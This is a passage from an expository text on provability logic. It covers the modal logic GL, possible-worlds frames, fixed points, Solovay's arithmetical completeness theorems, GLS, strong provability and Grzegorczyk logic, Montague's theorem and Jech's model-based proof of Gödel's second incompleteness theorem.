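Löb's rule holds inside GL as well. If GL proves □A → A, necessitation gives □(□A → A), Löb's axiom gives □A, and A follows. GL therefore proves an instance of reflection only where it also proves the consequent. GL also proves □¬□A → □B for any A and B, so if PA proves that even one sentence is unprovable in PA, it proves every sentence. To derive this, note that ¬□A implies ¬□⊥, so □¬□A implies □¬□⊥. By Löb's axiom for ⊥, this implies □⊥, which implies □B.

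### Condition 3 from Löb's axiom

GL's axioms do not include a counterpart to derivability condition 3, □A → □□A. Early versions of GL had it as a separate axiom, but it can be derived from the others. Smejda's Vienna thesis *Provability Logic* (2011) gives the derivation line by line, applying Löb's axiom to A ∧ □A instead of to A.

| Line | Theorem of GL | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → □A, and □B → □□A | B implies both A and □A |
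| 2 | A → (□B → B) | given A, □B supplies the other half of B, by line 1 |
| 3 | □A → □(□B → B) | necessitation and distribution, from line 2 |
| 4 | □(□B → B) → □B | Löb's axiom for B |
| 5 | □A → □B | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □A → □□A | lines 5 and 1 |

The proof that PA satisfies Löb's axiom uses condition 3, so condition 3 must still be proved in arithmetic, which takes a dozen tedious pages.

### Possible worlds

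A derivation shows that GL proves a formula, and logicians use possible-worlds models, also called Kripke models, to show that GL does not prove one. Such a model has a set of worlds, with arrows from some worlds to others, and assigns each letter a truth value at each world. The connectives work as usual within each world. A world is *reachable* from w if an arrow leads to it from w, and □A is true at w if A is true at every world reachable from w.

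A world with no outgoing arrows is an end world. Every formula □A is true there, even □⊥, because there is no reachable world at which A could fail.

The worlds and arrows without the letters' values form a frame. A formula is valid in a frame if it is true at every world however one assigns the values. The distribution axiom is valid in every frame. Löb's axiom is valid in exactly those frames that meet two conditions:

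- The arrows are transitive: if arrows lead from x to y and from y to z, an arrow also leads from x to z.
- There is no infinite ascending chain, meaning no endless path x₀ → x₁ → x₂ → …, even one that repeats worlds.

Suppose that a frame meets both conditions, but □(□A → A) is true and □A is false at some world x. Then A is false at some world reachable from x. If we keep moving from there along arrows to worlds where A is false, we must eventually stop, because there are no endless paths. We stop at a world y, reachable from x, where A is false but A is true at every world reachable from y. So □A is true at y. Since y is reachable from x, □A → A is also true at y. Hence A is true at y, which is a contradiction.

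Conversely, suppose that a frame has an endless path. Let p be false at the worlds on the path and true everywhere else. Then □p is false at every world on the path, so □p → p is true there. It is also true elsewhere, because p is. So □(□p → p) is true everywhere, but □p is false on the path, and Löb's axiom fails there. To show transitivity, let p be true at exactly the worlds reachable from x in one step. Then □p is true at x. If GL's theorems are valid in the frame, □□p is also true at x, so p is true at any world z two steps away, and z is therefore reachable from x in one step.

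No GL frame contains a world with an arrow to itself, because following that arrow repeatedly gives an endless path. A finite transitive frame has no endless paths exactly when none of its worlds has an arrow to itself.

### Two formulas on a three-world frame

Consider a frame with three worlds and the arrows a → b, b → c and a → c:

```
a ----> b ----> c
|               ^
+---------------+
```

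Let p be false at a and true at b and c. The table compares □p → p with ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, the modal form of Gödel's second theorem.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | false | true | true |
| □p | true | true | true |
| **□p → p** | **false** | true | true |
| ¬□⊥ | true | true | false |
| □¬□⊥ | false | false | true |
| ¬□¬□⊥ | true | true | false |
| **¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥** | true | true | true |

The false value at a shows that GL does not prove □p → p. An arrow from a to itself would have prevented this, because □p would then have required p at a. The three true values in the last row don't show that its formula holds in every GL frame, but a general argument does. If ¬□⊥ is true at a world, some arrow leaves it. Following arrows from that world must eventually lead to an end world, which no arrow leaves, because GL frames have no infinite paths. By transitivity, an arrow also runs directly from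 the starting world to the end world. □⊥ is true at the end world, so □¬□⊥ is false at the starting world.

Every formula valid in all GL frames is a theorem of GL. Krister Segerberg proved this in 1971, and Dick de Jongh and Saul Kripke proved it independently. Segerberg also showed that a formula is a theorem if it is valid in all finite trees. These are finite frames with a single starting world, called the root, whose branches never rejoin. So if GL does not prove a formula, the formula is false at the root of some finite tree.

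The usual method of proving such results, which takes all maximal consistent sets of formulas as worlds, fails for GL. Any finite part of the infinite list ◇p₀, □(p₀ → ◇p₁), □(p₁ → ◇p₂), … is true at some world of some GL frame, but the whole list would require an endless path, which no GL frame contains. Japaridze and de Jongh's survey *The Logic of Provability* (1998) therefore builds worlds only from the subformulas of the formula in question and their negations. An arrow leads from w to w′ if two conditions hold: for every □D in w, both D and □D are in w′, and w′ contains some boxed formula that w lacks. The second condition rules out arrows from a world to itself.

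Their proof uses Löb's axiom at one point. If □C is not in w, the proof needs a world reachable from w that contains □C and ¬C. If no consistent set could serve as that world, GL could derive □C → C from the formulas D and □D for each □D in w. It could then derive □(□C → C) from the boxed formulas in w, so by Löb's axiom □C would be in w, contradicting the assumption.

### Computing fixed points

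GL has no diagonal lemma, but it can settle what many self-referential sentences amount to. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which every occurrence of p lies inside a box. The fixed-point theorem states that there is a formula B, which does not contain p and has no letters that A(p) lacks, such that

GL proves B ↔ A(B).

The solution is also unique: if GL proves C ↔ A(C) as well, it proves B ↔ C.

De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in the mid-1970s that fixed points exist; *Lewis and Brouwer meet Strong Löb* (2024) dates de Jongh's unpublished proofs to 1974. Kurahashi and Okawa point out in *Effectively constructible fixed points in Sacchetti's modal logics of provability* (2018) that Sambin's proof is purely syntactic and gives a procedure for constructing the fixed point. Claudio Bernardi was the first to prove that fixed points are unique.

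The restriction to boxed occurrences is necessary because without it, p ↔ ¬p would have to have a solution and p ↔ p would have to have only one. When p occurs only inside boxes, the truth of A(p) at a world depends on p only at the worlds reachable from there. Starting at the end worlds and working backwards therefore determines p's value at each world.

A world's rank is the length of the longest path that starts there. End worlds have rank 0, and by transitivity a world of positive rank has arrows to worlds of every lower rank. The formula □⊥ is true only at worlds of rank 0. The symbol ⊤ abbreviates ¬⊥, which is true at every world.

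| Rank | p ↔ ¬□p | p ↔ □p | p ↔ □¬p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p false | p true | p true |
| 1 | p true | p true | p false |
| 2 or more | p true | p true | p false |
| **Fixed point** | **¬□⊥** | **⊤** | **□⊥** |

At an end world □p is true, so p ↔ ¬□p makes p false. Every other world has an arrow to an end world, where p is false, so at these other worlds □p is false and p is true. Hence p has the same truth value as ¬□⊥ at every world. In arithmetic, PA therefore proves that Gödel's sentence is equivalent to Con(PA), and any two sentences built to express their own unprovability are equivalent.

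For p ↔ □p, p is true at the end worlds, because □p holds trivially where no world is accessible, and so p is true at each rank above. The fixed point is ⊤, which agrees with Löb's answer to Henkin's question, that a sentence provably equivalent to the statement of its own provability is provable.

The equation p ↔ □¬p describes a sentence that expresses its own refutability. The calculation makes it equivalent to □⊥, the statement that PA is inconsistent. We can check this without using worlds by putting □⊥ in place of p and showing that GL proves the result, □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because an inconsistent theory proves everything. The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom for ⊥, because ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥. The sentence □⊥ is false, and PA neither proves nor refutes it.

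A fixed point may also contain other letters. The sentence ψ in Löb's proof satisfied ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), which corresponds to p ↔ (□p → q). The solution is □q → q, since □(□q → q) is equivalent to □q by Löb's axiom. So the ψ that the diagonal lemma supplied is equivalent to □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem.

Japaridze and de Jongh regard the significance of the fixed-point theorem as largely negative. Diagonalizing purely modal formulas cannot produce arithmetical sentences with essentially new properties, because each such sentence is equivalent to one without self-reference. This is one reason interesting fixed points often compare the sizes of proofs, as Rosser's predicate does. GL's language cannot express such comparisons. The theorem is useful for programs that cooperate by proof, however, because the same backward calculation gives the outcomes of their games.

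### Solovay's theorem

Solovay's first completeness theorem states that GL proves a modal formula if and only if PA proves it under every realization. The direction from GL to PA is the easy one described above. The other direction requires finding, for each formula A that GL does not prove, a realization under which PA does not prove A.

By Segerberg's result, A is false at the root of a finite tree. We number the root 1 and the other worlds 2 to n. Solovay copied this tree into arithmetic by giving each world w a sentence S_w that, as far as PA can prove, behaves as w does in the model. We then add a world 0 with arrows to all the others and define a function h that moves through the worlds as follows.

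- h(0) = 0.
- If m codes a PA proof that h does not settle at w, and an arrow leads from h(m) to w, then h(m + 1) = w.
- Otherwise h(m + 1) = h(m).

S_w is the sentence "h eventually settles at w", so h moves to w only if there is a proof of ¬S_w. A version of the diagonal lemma justifies this definition, which looks circular because h depends on proofs about the sentences S_w, and these sentences are about h. Smejda repeats Sergei Artemov's comparison of h to a refugee whom a country admits only with proof that he will not stay there forever, and who may never return to a country he has left.

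PA proves the following about the journey.

1. *The function settles at exactly one world.* It moves only along arrows, and the frame is finite, so it must stop.
2. *If an arrow leads from w to u, then S_w → ¬□¬S_u.* Every theorem has proofs with arbitrarily large codes, since one can always pad a proof with useless lines. If ¬S_u had a proof, h would meet another one after arriving at w, and would move on to u.
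3. *If w is not 0, then S_w implies that PA proves "h settles at some world reachable from w".* That h has reached w is a Σ1 fact, so PA proves it, and also that h must settle at w or at a world reachable from w. But h moved to w on a proof of ¬S_w, which excludes w itself.

The function h never moves. If it settled at a world w other than 0, PA would have proved ¬S_w and S_w would be true, which is impossible because PA proves only truths. So S_0 is true. By item 2, PA then does not prove ¬S_w for any world w other than 0, so each of these S_w is consistent with PA. Although S_0 is true, PA does not prove it, since it would then also prove ¬S_1.

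Solovay's construction generalises Gödel's from one world to any finite tree. If the tree consists of world 1 alone, h moves exactly when PA proves ¬S_1, and ¬S_1 is equivalent to S_0. So PA proves S_0 ↔ ¬□S_0, and S_0 is Gödel's sentence. S_1 is the sentence from the last column of the fixed-point table, which is equivalent to its own refutability.

### From a countermodel to unprovable sentences

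The realization translates each letter p as the disjunction of the sentences S_w for the worlds w, from 1 to n, at which p is true (or as ⊥ if there are none). Write B* for the translation of a formula B. For every world w from 1 to n and every modal formula B,

- if B is true at w, PA proves S_w → B*;
- if B is false at w, PA proves S_w → ¬B*.

The proof is by induction on the complexity of B, and only the case of □ is not routine. Suppose that □C is true at w. Then C is true at every world u reachable from w, so by the induction hypothesis PA proves S_u → C* for each such u. By item 3, S_w implies that PA proves the disjunction of these S_u, so S_w implies □C*. Now suppose that □C is false at w. Then C is false at some reachable u, and by the induction hypothesis PA proves S_u → ¬C*. A proof of C* would therefore yield a proof of ¬S_u. By item 2, S_w implies that PA does not prove ¬S_u,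 so S_w implies ¬□C*.

Since A is false at world 1, PA proves S_1 → ¬A*. But S_1 is consistent with PA, so PA does not prove A*, which completes the proof.

For example, the formula ◇v → (◇u → ◇(v ∧ u)) would mean that any two sentences that are each consistent with PA are also consistent with PA together. It fails at the root of a tree with arrows from the root to two end worlds, 2 and 3, where v is true only at 2 and u only at 3. The construction translates v as S_2 and u as S_3. Each is consistent with PA, but they contradict each other because h cannot have two limits. The same tree refutes □v ∨ □¬v, and PA can neither prove nor refute S_2.

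The sentences S_w are hard to picture. *Solovay's Completeness without Fixed Points* (Pakhomov, 2017) gives, for the same formula, a pair of sentences defined without self-reference. Let log\*(x) be the number of steps one can take in the sequence 0, 1, 2, 4, 16, 65536, … without exceeding x, where each number is 2 to the power of the one before. Pakhomov translates v as "there is a PA proof of 0 = 1, and log\* of the smallest one is even", and u as the same statement with "odd". Both sentences are false, and they exclude each other, but PA refutes neither.

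Sambin had cited Solovay's theorem as an important theorem with essentially only one proof. Pakhomov's proof was, to his knowledge, the first to differ in the key step, though it still relies on Gödel's second theorem and on other results whose proofs use the diagonal lemma. In *Solovay's Construction via Proof Search*, Becker and Sierra Miranda (2026) keep Solovay's function but replace the possible-worlds model. They treat the search for a proof of A as a game between a verifier and a refuter. If A has no proof, the refuter has a winning strategy, which is a finite tree, and they copy that tree into arithmetic. This helps with logics of two provability predicates that no class of frames characterises, for which earlier proofs needed more complicated models.

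Henk, in *A new perspective on the arithmetical completeness of GL*, also gives the worlds of the tree an arithmetical meaning by matching them with nonstandard models of PA in which S_0 is false. An arrow leads from one model to another if the first defines the second, together with a truth predicate for it. Then □φ is true in a model exactly when φ is true in every model its arrows lead to.

### What the theorem gives, and what it leaves out

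Although no algorithm decides which arithmetical sentences PA proves, there is one that decides, for any modal formula, whether PA proves all of its translations. This is possible because every formula that GL doesn't prove has a finite countermodel of bounded size. Smejda notes that for a formula of length n, it is enough to check frames with at most 2ⁿ worlds. A program that searches the trees one branch at a time needs only memory polynomial in n. The problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory.

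According to a stronger version of the theorem, a single realization works for all formulas. It assigns a fixed arithmetical sentence to each propositional letter, and PA proves the resulting translation of a formula exactly when GL proves the formula.

The theorem holds for PA and for every other theory that has a mechanically recognisable set of axioms, proves no false Σ1 sentence, and proves both induction for formulas with bounded quantifiers and the totality of exponentiation. It is not known whether the theorem holds for certain weaker theories, and the answer may depend on unsolved problems in computational complexity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes this generality as a weakness, because GL cannot distinguish between theories that differ in important ways, such as those with finitely many axioms and those with infinitely many.

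Some unsound theories have a provability logic other than GL. One is the theory T from the first section, PA + ¬Con(PA), which proves its own inconsistency statement □_T⊥. Japaridze and de Jongh report Albert Visser's result that the provability logic of T consists of exactly the formulas that follow from □⊥ in GL. So □A is a law of this logic for every A, but □p → p still is not.

Solovay's first theorem concerns what PA proves. The formula □p → p is not a theorem of GL, although all its translations are true. His second theorem concerns GLS, the logic of the formulas whose translations are all true.

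GL also has no quantifiers. It cannot express the gap between proving every case and proving the generalisation, which in a richer language is the failure of

∀x □A(x) → □∀x A(x).

It fails when A(x) is "x does not code a proof of ⊥", because PA does not prove Con(PA). The converse implication holds for every A(x).

According to Smejda, logicians long believed after 1976 that adding ordinary quantifier logic to GL would capture the quantified laws. Franco Montagna showed in 1984 that the resulting system lacks the fixed-point property and is complete neither for frames nor for arithmetic. Valery Vardanyan then showed that no mechanically recognisable list of axioms captures these laws. A quantified formula is always provable if *for every* realization *there is* a proof, and Vardanyan proved that the set of always provable formulas is as complex as any set whose definition has that form.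 A computer can list the theorems of a system with mechanically recognisable axioms one by one, so they form a simpler kind of set.

Ana de Almeida Borges and Joost Joosten found a fragment of quantified provability logic, using only ∧, ◇ and ∀, that is both decidable and arithmetically complete. Its formulas cannot express the reflection schema because they lack negation and implication.

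## GLS and strong provability, two modal logics of soundness

A modal formula is *always true* if its translation is true in N under every realization. Since PA proves only truths, a formula that is always provable is also always true. The converse fails because □p → p and ¬□⊥ are always true but not always provable. The second formula has no sentence letters, so its only translation is Con(PA).

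### A logic without necessitation

GLS is the logic of the always true formulas. Its axioms are all the theorems of GL and all formulas of the form □A → A, and its only rule is modus ponens. Suppose that we added the rule "from A infer □A". Three lines would then give a contradiction:

1. □⊥ → ⊥ is an axiom.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥) follows by the new rule.
3. □⊥ follows by Löb's axiom, and ⊥ follows from □⊥ and line 1.

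Line 1 translates into Con(PA), which is true, but line 2 translates into the claim that PA proves Con(PA), which is false. Necessitation preserves provability in PA, but it can turn a truth that PA does not prove into a falsehood. If GL proves A, GLS still proves □A, because GL also proves □A and every theorem of GL is an axiom of GLS.

A derivation is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the new axioms. GLS therefore proves A exactly when GL proves

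(□B₁ → B₁) ∧ … ∧ (□Bₖ → Bₖ) → A

for some formulas B₁, …, Bₖ. Japaridze and de Jongh, who call the logic S, use this as its definition.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* describes Japaridze's logic D, which extends GL with ¬□⊥ and all formulas □(□A ∨ □B) → (□A ∨ □B). These axioms are the instances of reflection for ⊥ and for □A ∨ □B, both of which translate into Σ1 sentences, so they express only part of Σ1-soundness. D lies strictly between GL and GLS, and it does not prove □p → p.

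### Solovay's second theorem

Solovay's second completeness theorem states that GLS proves a modal formula if and only if all its translations are true in N. His proof also shows which instances of reflection a derivation of A needs. They are the ones for the boxed subformulas of A, meaning the formulas □B that occur somewhere in A:

GLS proves A if and only if GL proves S(A) → A,

where S(A) is the conjunction of □B → B for all boxed subformulas □B of A.

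If GL proves S(A) → A, then GLS proves A by modus ponens. If GLS proves A, then every translation of A is true, because the axioms' translations are true and modus ponens preserves truth. It remains to show that if GL does not prove S(A) → A, then some translation of A is false.

In that case there is a finite tree with a root at which A is false and every conjunct of S(A) is true. Solovay's function h again moves through the tree, but it now starts at the root, numbered 0, instead of at an extra world placed before the root. Each letter p becomes the disjunction of the sentences S_w for all worlds w, including 0, at which p is true.

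The earlier argument matched truth at a world w with what PA can derive from S_w, but only for worlds other than the root, 0. It relied on h having moved to w on a proof of ¬S_w, and h never moves to 0. At the root, the argument uses the conjuncts of S(A) instead. Suppose □C is a subformula of A and is true at the root. Then C is true at every other world, and since □C → C is true at the root, C is true there too. By the induction hypothesis, PA proves S_w → C* for every world w. PA also proves that h settles at one of the worlds, so it proves C*, and hence □C*. If □C is false at the root, the earlier argument works unchanged.

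A is false at world 0, so PA proves S_0 → ¬A*. Since h never moves, S_0 is true, and therefore A* is false.

The first theorem requires only that PA proves no false Σ1 sentences, but the second requires reflection to be true for every sentence. The second theorem fails for the theory T = PA + ¬Con(PA) with its own box □_T. If p stands for □⊥, which is ¬Con(PA), then □_T p is true because p is an axiom of T, but p is false.

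### Deciding formulas with the reduction

The reduction turns any question about GLS into one about GL, for which there is an algorithm. Here are two examples.

The only boxed subformula of ¬□⊥ is □⊥, so GLS proves ¬□⊥ if and only if GL proves (□⊥ → ⊥) → ¬□⊥. GL proves this formula because it is a tautology.

The formula ¬□¬□⊥ has two boxed subformulas, □⊥ and □¬□⊥. The reflection axiom for the first is □⊥ → ⊥, which is ¬□⊥. GL proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□¬□⊥, the modal form of Gödel's second theorem, so GLS proves ¬□¬□⊥. In arithmetic, this formula means that PA does not prove its own consistency, which is true but not provable in PA.

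Removing the outer negation gives □¬□⊥, which has the same two boxed subformulas. In a model with two worlds and one arrow, from a to b, ¬□⊥ is true at a, but □¬□⊥ is false there because □⊥ is true at b. Both instances of reflection are true at a, so GL does not prove the required implication, and therefore GLS does not prove □¬□⊥.

A formula without letters has only one translation, so either that formula or its negation is always true. GLS therefore proves one of the two, whereas GL proves neither ¬□⊥ nor □⊥. For quantified modal logic, however, Smejda proves that no arithmetical formula defines the set of always true formulas.

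### Where the reflection instances have proofs

PA does not prove all translations of GLS's theorems. PA₁, which extends PA with PA's reflection schema, does prove them all, because its axioms include every translation of □A → A. Conversely, if PA₁ proves every translation of a formula, those translations are all true because PA₁ is sound, so GLS proves the formula.

*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* generalizes this by defining the provability logic of a theory T *relative to* a theory U as the set of modal formulas whose translations are all provable in U when the box means provability in T. GL is the provability logic of PA relative to PA, and GLS is that of PA relative to PA₁. Replacing PA₁ with a stronger sound theory still gives GLS, because GLS already contains every modal formula whose translations are all true.

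The necessitation rule is missing because the box refers to provability in PA, not in PA₁. PA₁ proves □φ → φ, but □(□φ → φ) means that PA proves it too, which PA usually does not.

### Provable and true

GLS keeps the ordinary box but gives up the rule of necessitation. A logic can retain this rule if its box instead stands for *strong provability*, written ⊡A and defined as A ∧ □A. The formula ⊡φ means that φ is true and PA proves it.

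PA proves ⊡φ → φ for every φ, because φ is one half of ⊡φ. The derivability conditions carry over as well:

- If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ, and therefore ⊡φ.
- PA proves ⊡(φ → ψ) → (⊡φ → ⊡ψ), by modus ponens for the unboxed halves and condition 2 for the boxed ones.
- PA proves ⊡φ → ⊡⊡φ, because □φ implies □□φ, and □φ and □□φ together imply □(φ ∧ □φ).

With □ in place of ⊡, these are the laws of S4, a modal logic older than provability logic. Its axioms are the tautologies, □A → A, □A → □□A and the distribution axiom, and its rules are modus ponens and necessitation.

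Gödel connected S4 with provability in 1933, while looking for an interpretation of intuitionistic logic, the logic of constructive mathematics. In that logic "p or not p" is not a general law, because one may have neither a proof nor a refutation of p. Gödel translated intuitionistic formulas into S4, reading □ as "provable" (*beweisbar*). In one version of the translation, p ∨ ¬p becomes □p ∨ □¬□p, which S4 does not prove.

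The laws of S4 suit provability in an informal sense, where a statement is provable if mathematicians could establish it by correct reasoning of any kind. A correct proof establishes a truth, so □A → A is plausible. This argument is itself correct reasoning, so □(□A → A) is plausible too. Gödel remarked in the same paper that the laws do not suit provability in a fixed formal theory. S4 proves □(□⊥ → ⊥), and if □ is read as provability in PA, this formula means that PA proves its own consistency. *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021) remarks that S4 was thus left as a provability logic without an appropriate semantics.

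Strong provability supplies an arithmetical reading under which every theorem of S4 is always provable. The troublesome formula becomes ⊡(⊡⊥ → ⊥), which PA proves easily, since ⊡⊥ has ⊥ as one of its halves. (A different reading, which *Provability Interpretation of Propositional and Modal Logics* (2017) develops, assigns boxes to different theories in a hierarchy.)

### S4Grz

Strong provability also obeys a law that S4 does not prove, Grzegorczyk's axiom:

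⊡(⊡(A → ⊡A) → A) → A.

To see that GL proves it, suppose that it fails at some world x of a GL frame. Then the antecedent is true at x and A is false there. By the antecedent, ⊡(A → ⊡A) → A is true at x, so ⊡(A → ⊡A) is false there. But A → ⊡A is true at x because A is false, so it must fail at some world y reachable from x, where A is true but ⊡A is false. So A is false at some world z reachable from y. By transitivity, z is also reachable from x, so the antecedent is true at z and the argument repeats from there. This produces an endless path, which GL frames do not allow.

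S4 with this axiom, written with □, is the logic S4Grz, or Grz for short. It is the logic of strong provability, meaning that it proves a formula if and only if PA proves all the formula's translations with □ read as ⊡. Robert Goldblatt and George Boolos proved this in papers cited in *Provability, truth, and modal logic* (Boolos 1980).

The connection with GL is easiest to see in frames. ⊡A is true at a world when A is true there and at every reachable world, so ⊡ behaves like an ordinary box on the same frame with an arrow added from each world to itself. Adding these arrows to the finite GL frames gives exactly the finite partial orders, whose logic is S4Grz. S4Grz is therefore the logic of ⊡ in GL, and Solovay's first theorem carries this result over to PA.

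S4Grz proves more than S4, so Gödel's S4 is not exactly the logic of strong provability. The difference does not matter for intuitionistic logic. *The Monadic Grzegorczyk Logic* (2024) notes that both intuitionistic propositional logic and Grz embed faithfully into GL, meaning that a formula is a theorem exactly when its translation is. Both can therefore be interpreted using PA's provability predicate.

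For example, let p stand for □⊥ in the translation of p ∨ ¬p, which is now ⊡p ∨ ⊡¬⊡p. The first half, ⊡□⊥, is equivalent to □⊥. The second half reduces to ⊡¬□⊥, the claim that PA is consistent and proves its own consistency. PA refutes this claim, so the whole disjunction is equivalent to □⊥, which is false.

### No gap between always true and always provable

For ordinary provability, some formulas are always true but not always provable. If every box in a formula is a ⊡, however, the formula is always true exactly when it is always provable. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* includes a machine-checked proof that GL and GLS prove the same formulas of this kind.

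A small change to the possible-worlds model shows why. Suppose GL does not prove such a formula A. Then A is false at the root w of some finite tree. We add a new root w′ before w, with arrows to every other world and the same letters true as at w. Every formula built with ⊡ has the same truth value at w′ as at w, because the only extra world ⊡ covers at w′ is w′ itself, which is a copy of w. So A is false at w′ too.

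Every relevant instance of reflection is true at w′, because if □B is true at w′, then B is true at w, which is reachable from w′, and so B is also true at the copy w′. By the reduction above, GLS does not prove A either. Adding reflection for ordinary provability therefore yields no new laws of strong provability.

### What strong provability leaves out

PA proves ⊡φ → φ for every φ, but this does not amount to PA proving its own soundness. A reflection principle lets one infer φ from the fact that φ has a proof, whereas one must already have φ to obtain ⊡φ. Similarly, PA proves ¬⊡⊥, the counterpart of consistency, merely because it refutes ⊥, and it does not prove the consistency statement ¬□⊥ itself.

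The two notions of provability nevertheless agree in N. Since everything PA proves is true, φ ∧ □φ is true exactly when □φ is. So GLS proves □A ↔ ⊡A, but GL does not. The two notions differ inside a box, where □¬⊡⊥ is true and □¬□⊥ is false.

Strong provability satisfies the three derivability conditions and every instance of reflection. If Löb's theorem applied to it, PA would prove every sentence. The proof of Löb's theorem breaks down at its first line, which would require a sentence ψ for which PA proves

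ψ ↔ (⊡ψ → φ).

The diagonal lemma does not supply a fixed point of ⊡p → q, because ⊡ψ is ψ ∧ Prov(⌜ψ⌝), which contains ψ itself as well as its code. GL's fixed-point theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires every p to be inside a box, and ⊡p also contains p outside any box.

Strong provability is thus an operation on sentences, with a different conjunction for each φ. Applying the diagonal lemma to it, or claiming in general that whatever is strongly provable is true, requires a single formula P(x) for which PA proves P(⌜φ⌝) ↔ (φ ∧ □φ) for every φ. In N, Prov(x) holds of exactly the codes of strongly provable sentences, but PA does not prove all the equivalences. Could PA prove them all for another choice of P(x)?

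### Montague's theorem

Richard Montague proved in 1963 that none can, as part of an argument about treating necessity as a predicate of sentences.

**Montague's theorem.** Let T be a theory for which the diagonal lemma holds, and let P(x) be a formula of its language. Suppose that

- T proves P(⌜φ⌝) → φ for every sentence φ, and
- whenever T proves φ, T proves P(⌜φ⌝).

Then T is inconsistent.

The proof starts from a sentence γ that T proves equivalent to ¬P(⌜γ⌝). Each line is a theorem of T.

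| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | γ ↔ ¬P(⌜γ⌝) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | P(⌜γ⌝) → γ | first assumption |
| 3 | P(⌜γ⌝) → ¬γ | line 1 |
| 4 | ¬P(⌜γ⌝) | lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | γ | lines 1 and 4 |
| 6 | P(⌜γ⌝) | second assumption, applied to line 5 |

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other.

The formula P(x) we were looking for would meet both assumptions, so if PA is consistent, there is no such formula. The proof uses neither distribution nor condition 3, so it covers predicates to which Löb's theorem may not apply. It also strengthens Tarski's theorem, which assumes that T proves φ → P(⌜φ⌝) for every φ. Here T only has to prove P(⌜φ⌝) for every φ it proves.

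Halbach (2025), in *Diagonalization and the Paradoxes*, uses the same derivation against an account of knowledge. Suppose a knowledge predicate K obeys Kφ ↔ (JBφ ∧ φ), where JB means "justified belief", and a proof of φ lets one infer JBφ. Then K satisfies both of Montague's assumptions, and a contradiction follows. With "provable in PA" in place of "justified belief", K would be strong provability as a predicate.

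The theorem leaves room for a predicate with a restricted range. Halbach and Rossi (2024), in *Syntax, Truth, Paradox*, point out that when a predicate with certain properties cannot be defined, it may still be possible to add a typed one by axioms. For instance, one can extend PA's language with a truth predicate Tr for arithmetical sentences only. Then Tr(x) ∧ Prov(x) expresses strong provability for all of them at once. The sentence γ for this formula contains Tr, so it is not arithmetical, and the restricted form of reflection does not supply line 2. But the general statement now belongs to a richer language than PA's.

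Halbach and Rossi also present a variant that Richmond Thomason published in 1980. In this variant, the theory T proves, for every φ, that the conditional P(⌜φ⌝) → φ has the property P, but T need not prove the conditional itself. If P also satisfies the three derivability conditions in a theory that T extends, then T proves P(⌜ψ⌝) for every sentence ψ. This follows directly from the internalised form of Löb's theorem, □(□ψ → ψ) → □ψ. T can still be consistent, as PA + ¬Con(PA) is. That theory proves □(□φ → φ) for every φ and □ψ for every ψ. If P stands for what an idealised reasoner believes, then a reasoner who believes, for every sentence φ, that φ is true if it believes φ will believe every sentence.

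## Provability defined as truth in every model

The box can also be defined by truth in models. By the completeness theorem, PA proves φ exactly when φ is true in every model of PA, so the box could mean "true in every model" without mentioning proofs. PA still cannot prove reflection for this box. Whatever is true in every model is true in the standard one, but the models that PA can describe do not include the standard model.

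### Jech's argument in set theory

In set theory, models are sets, so statements about them can be written directly in its language. Jech (1994) used this in *On Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* to give a very short proof that set theory, if consistent, does not prove that it has a model. In an earlier version of the paper, Jech credits Petr Vopěnka with a 1966 proof that also replaces consistency with the existence of a model.

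Suppose set theory proves that it has a model. The proof uses only finitely many axioms. Let Γ be a finite list of axioms that includes these and is strong enough to define "model" and "satisfies". From here on, "model" means a model of Γ. Write M < N if N has an element m that is a model according to N, and M is the structure that m describes. A sentence φ is then true in M exactly when "m satisfies φ" is true in N. So if K < M and M < N, then K < N.

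By diagonalization, there is a sentence A that is provably equivalent to "A is false in some model". So A is true in a model N exactly when A is false in some M < N. The contradiction takes five steps:

1. Γ is consistent, so it has a model. If A is true in that model, A is false in some smaller one. Either way, A is false in some model M.
2. Γ proves that a model exists, and M satisfies Γ, so there is a model N < M.
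3. Since A is false in M, A is true in every model below M, including N.
4. Since A is true in N, A is false in some K < N.
5. But K < M, so by step 3 A is true in K.

PA's variables range only over numbers, so the argument does not apply to PA directly. Jech instead uses a richer theory that proves the completeness theorem but proves no arithmetical sentences beyond PA's, and PA can verify that it proves no more of them. So if PA proved its own consistency, the richer theory would prove its own consistency too. By the completeness theorem, it would then prove that it has a model, and the five steps would apply to it.

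Henryk Kotlarski stayed within arithmetic by replacing models with complete consistent theories, which contain every sentence or its negation. He used Hilbert and Bernays's theorem that any consistent theory with mechanically recognisable axioms has a model definable by arithmetical formulas. According to *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020), Kreisel was the first to derive Gödel's second theorem from this result. Another of Kotlarski's proofs combined the Hilbert-Bernays theorem with fast-growing functions, and he later turned that proof into a proof-theoretic one that doesn't use the theorem.

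### Models that a number can code

Berarducci and Mamino (2021), in *Provability Logic: Models within Models in Peano Arithmetic*, keep Jech's idea but consider only models simple enough for a single number to code. They use neither formal consistency nor the completeness theorem inside PA.

Any countable model of PA can take the ordinary numbers as its elements, but its addition and multiplication may then differ from the usual ones. A *Σ2-model* is a model on the ordinary numbers whose truths form a Σ2 set, which is a set defined by a formula that starts with "there is an x such that for every y" and ends with a checkable condition. Each truth is a pair of a formula φ and an assignment s of elements to φ's variables that makes φ true in the model. The assignment is coded as a single number s, and the exponents in the prime factorization of s + 1 give the variables' values. For example,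 11 + 1 = 2² × 3¹, so the number 11 assigns 2 to x₀, 1 to x₁ and 0 to every other variable.

The assignments are necessary because a nonstandard model has elements that no numeral names. A list of true sentences would not show which element makes "there is an x such that φ(x)" true. Describing only the model's addition and multiplication would not be enough either. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) points out that PA would then have no straightforward way to express that the model satisfies infinitely many axioms.

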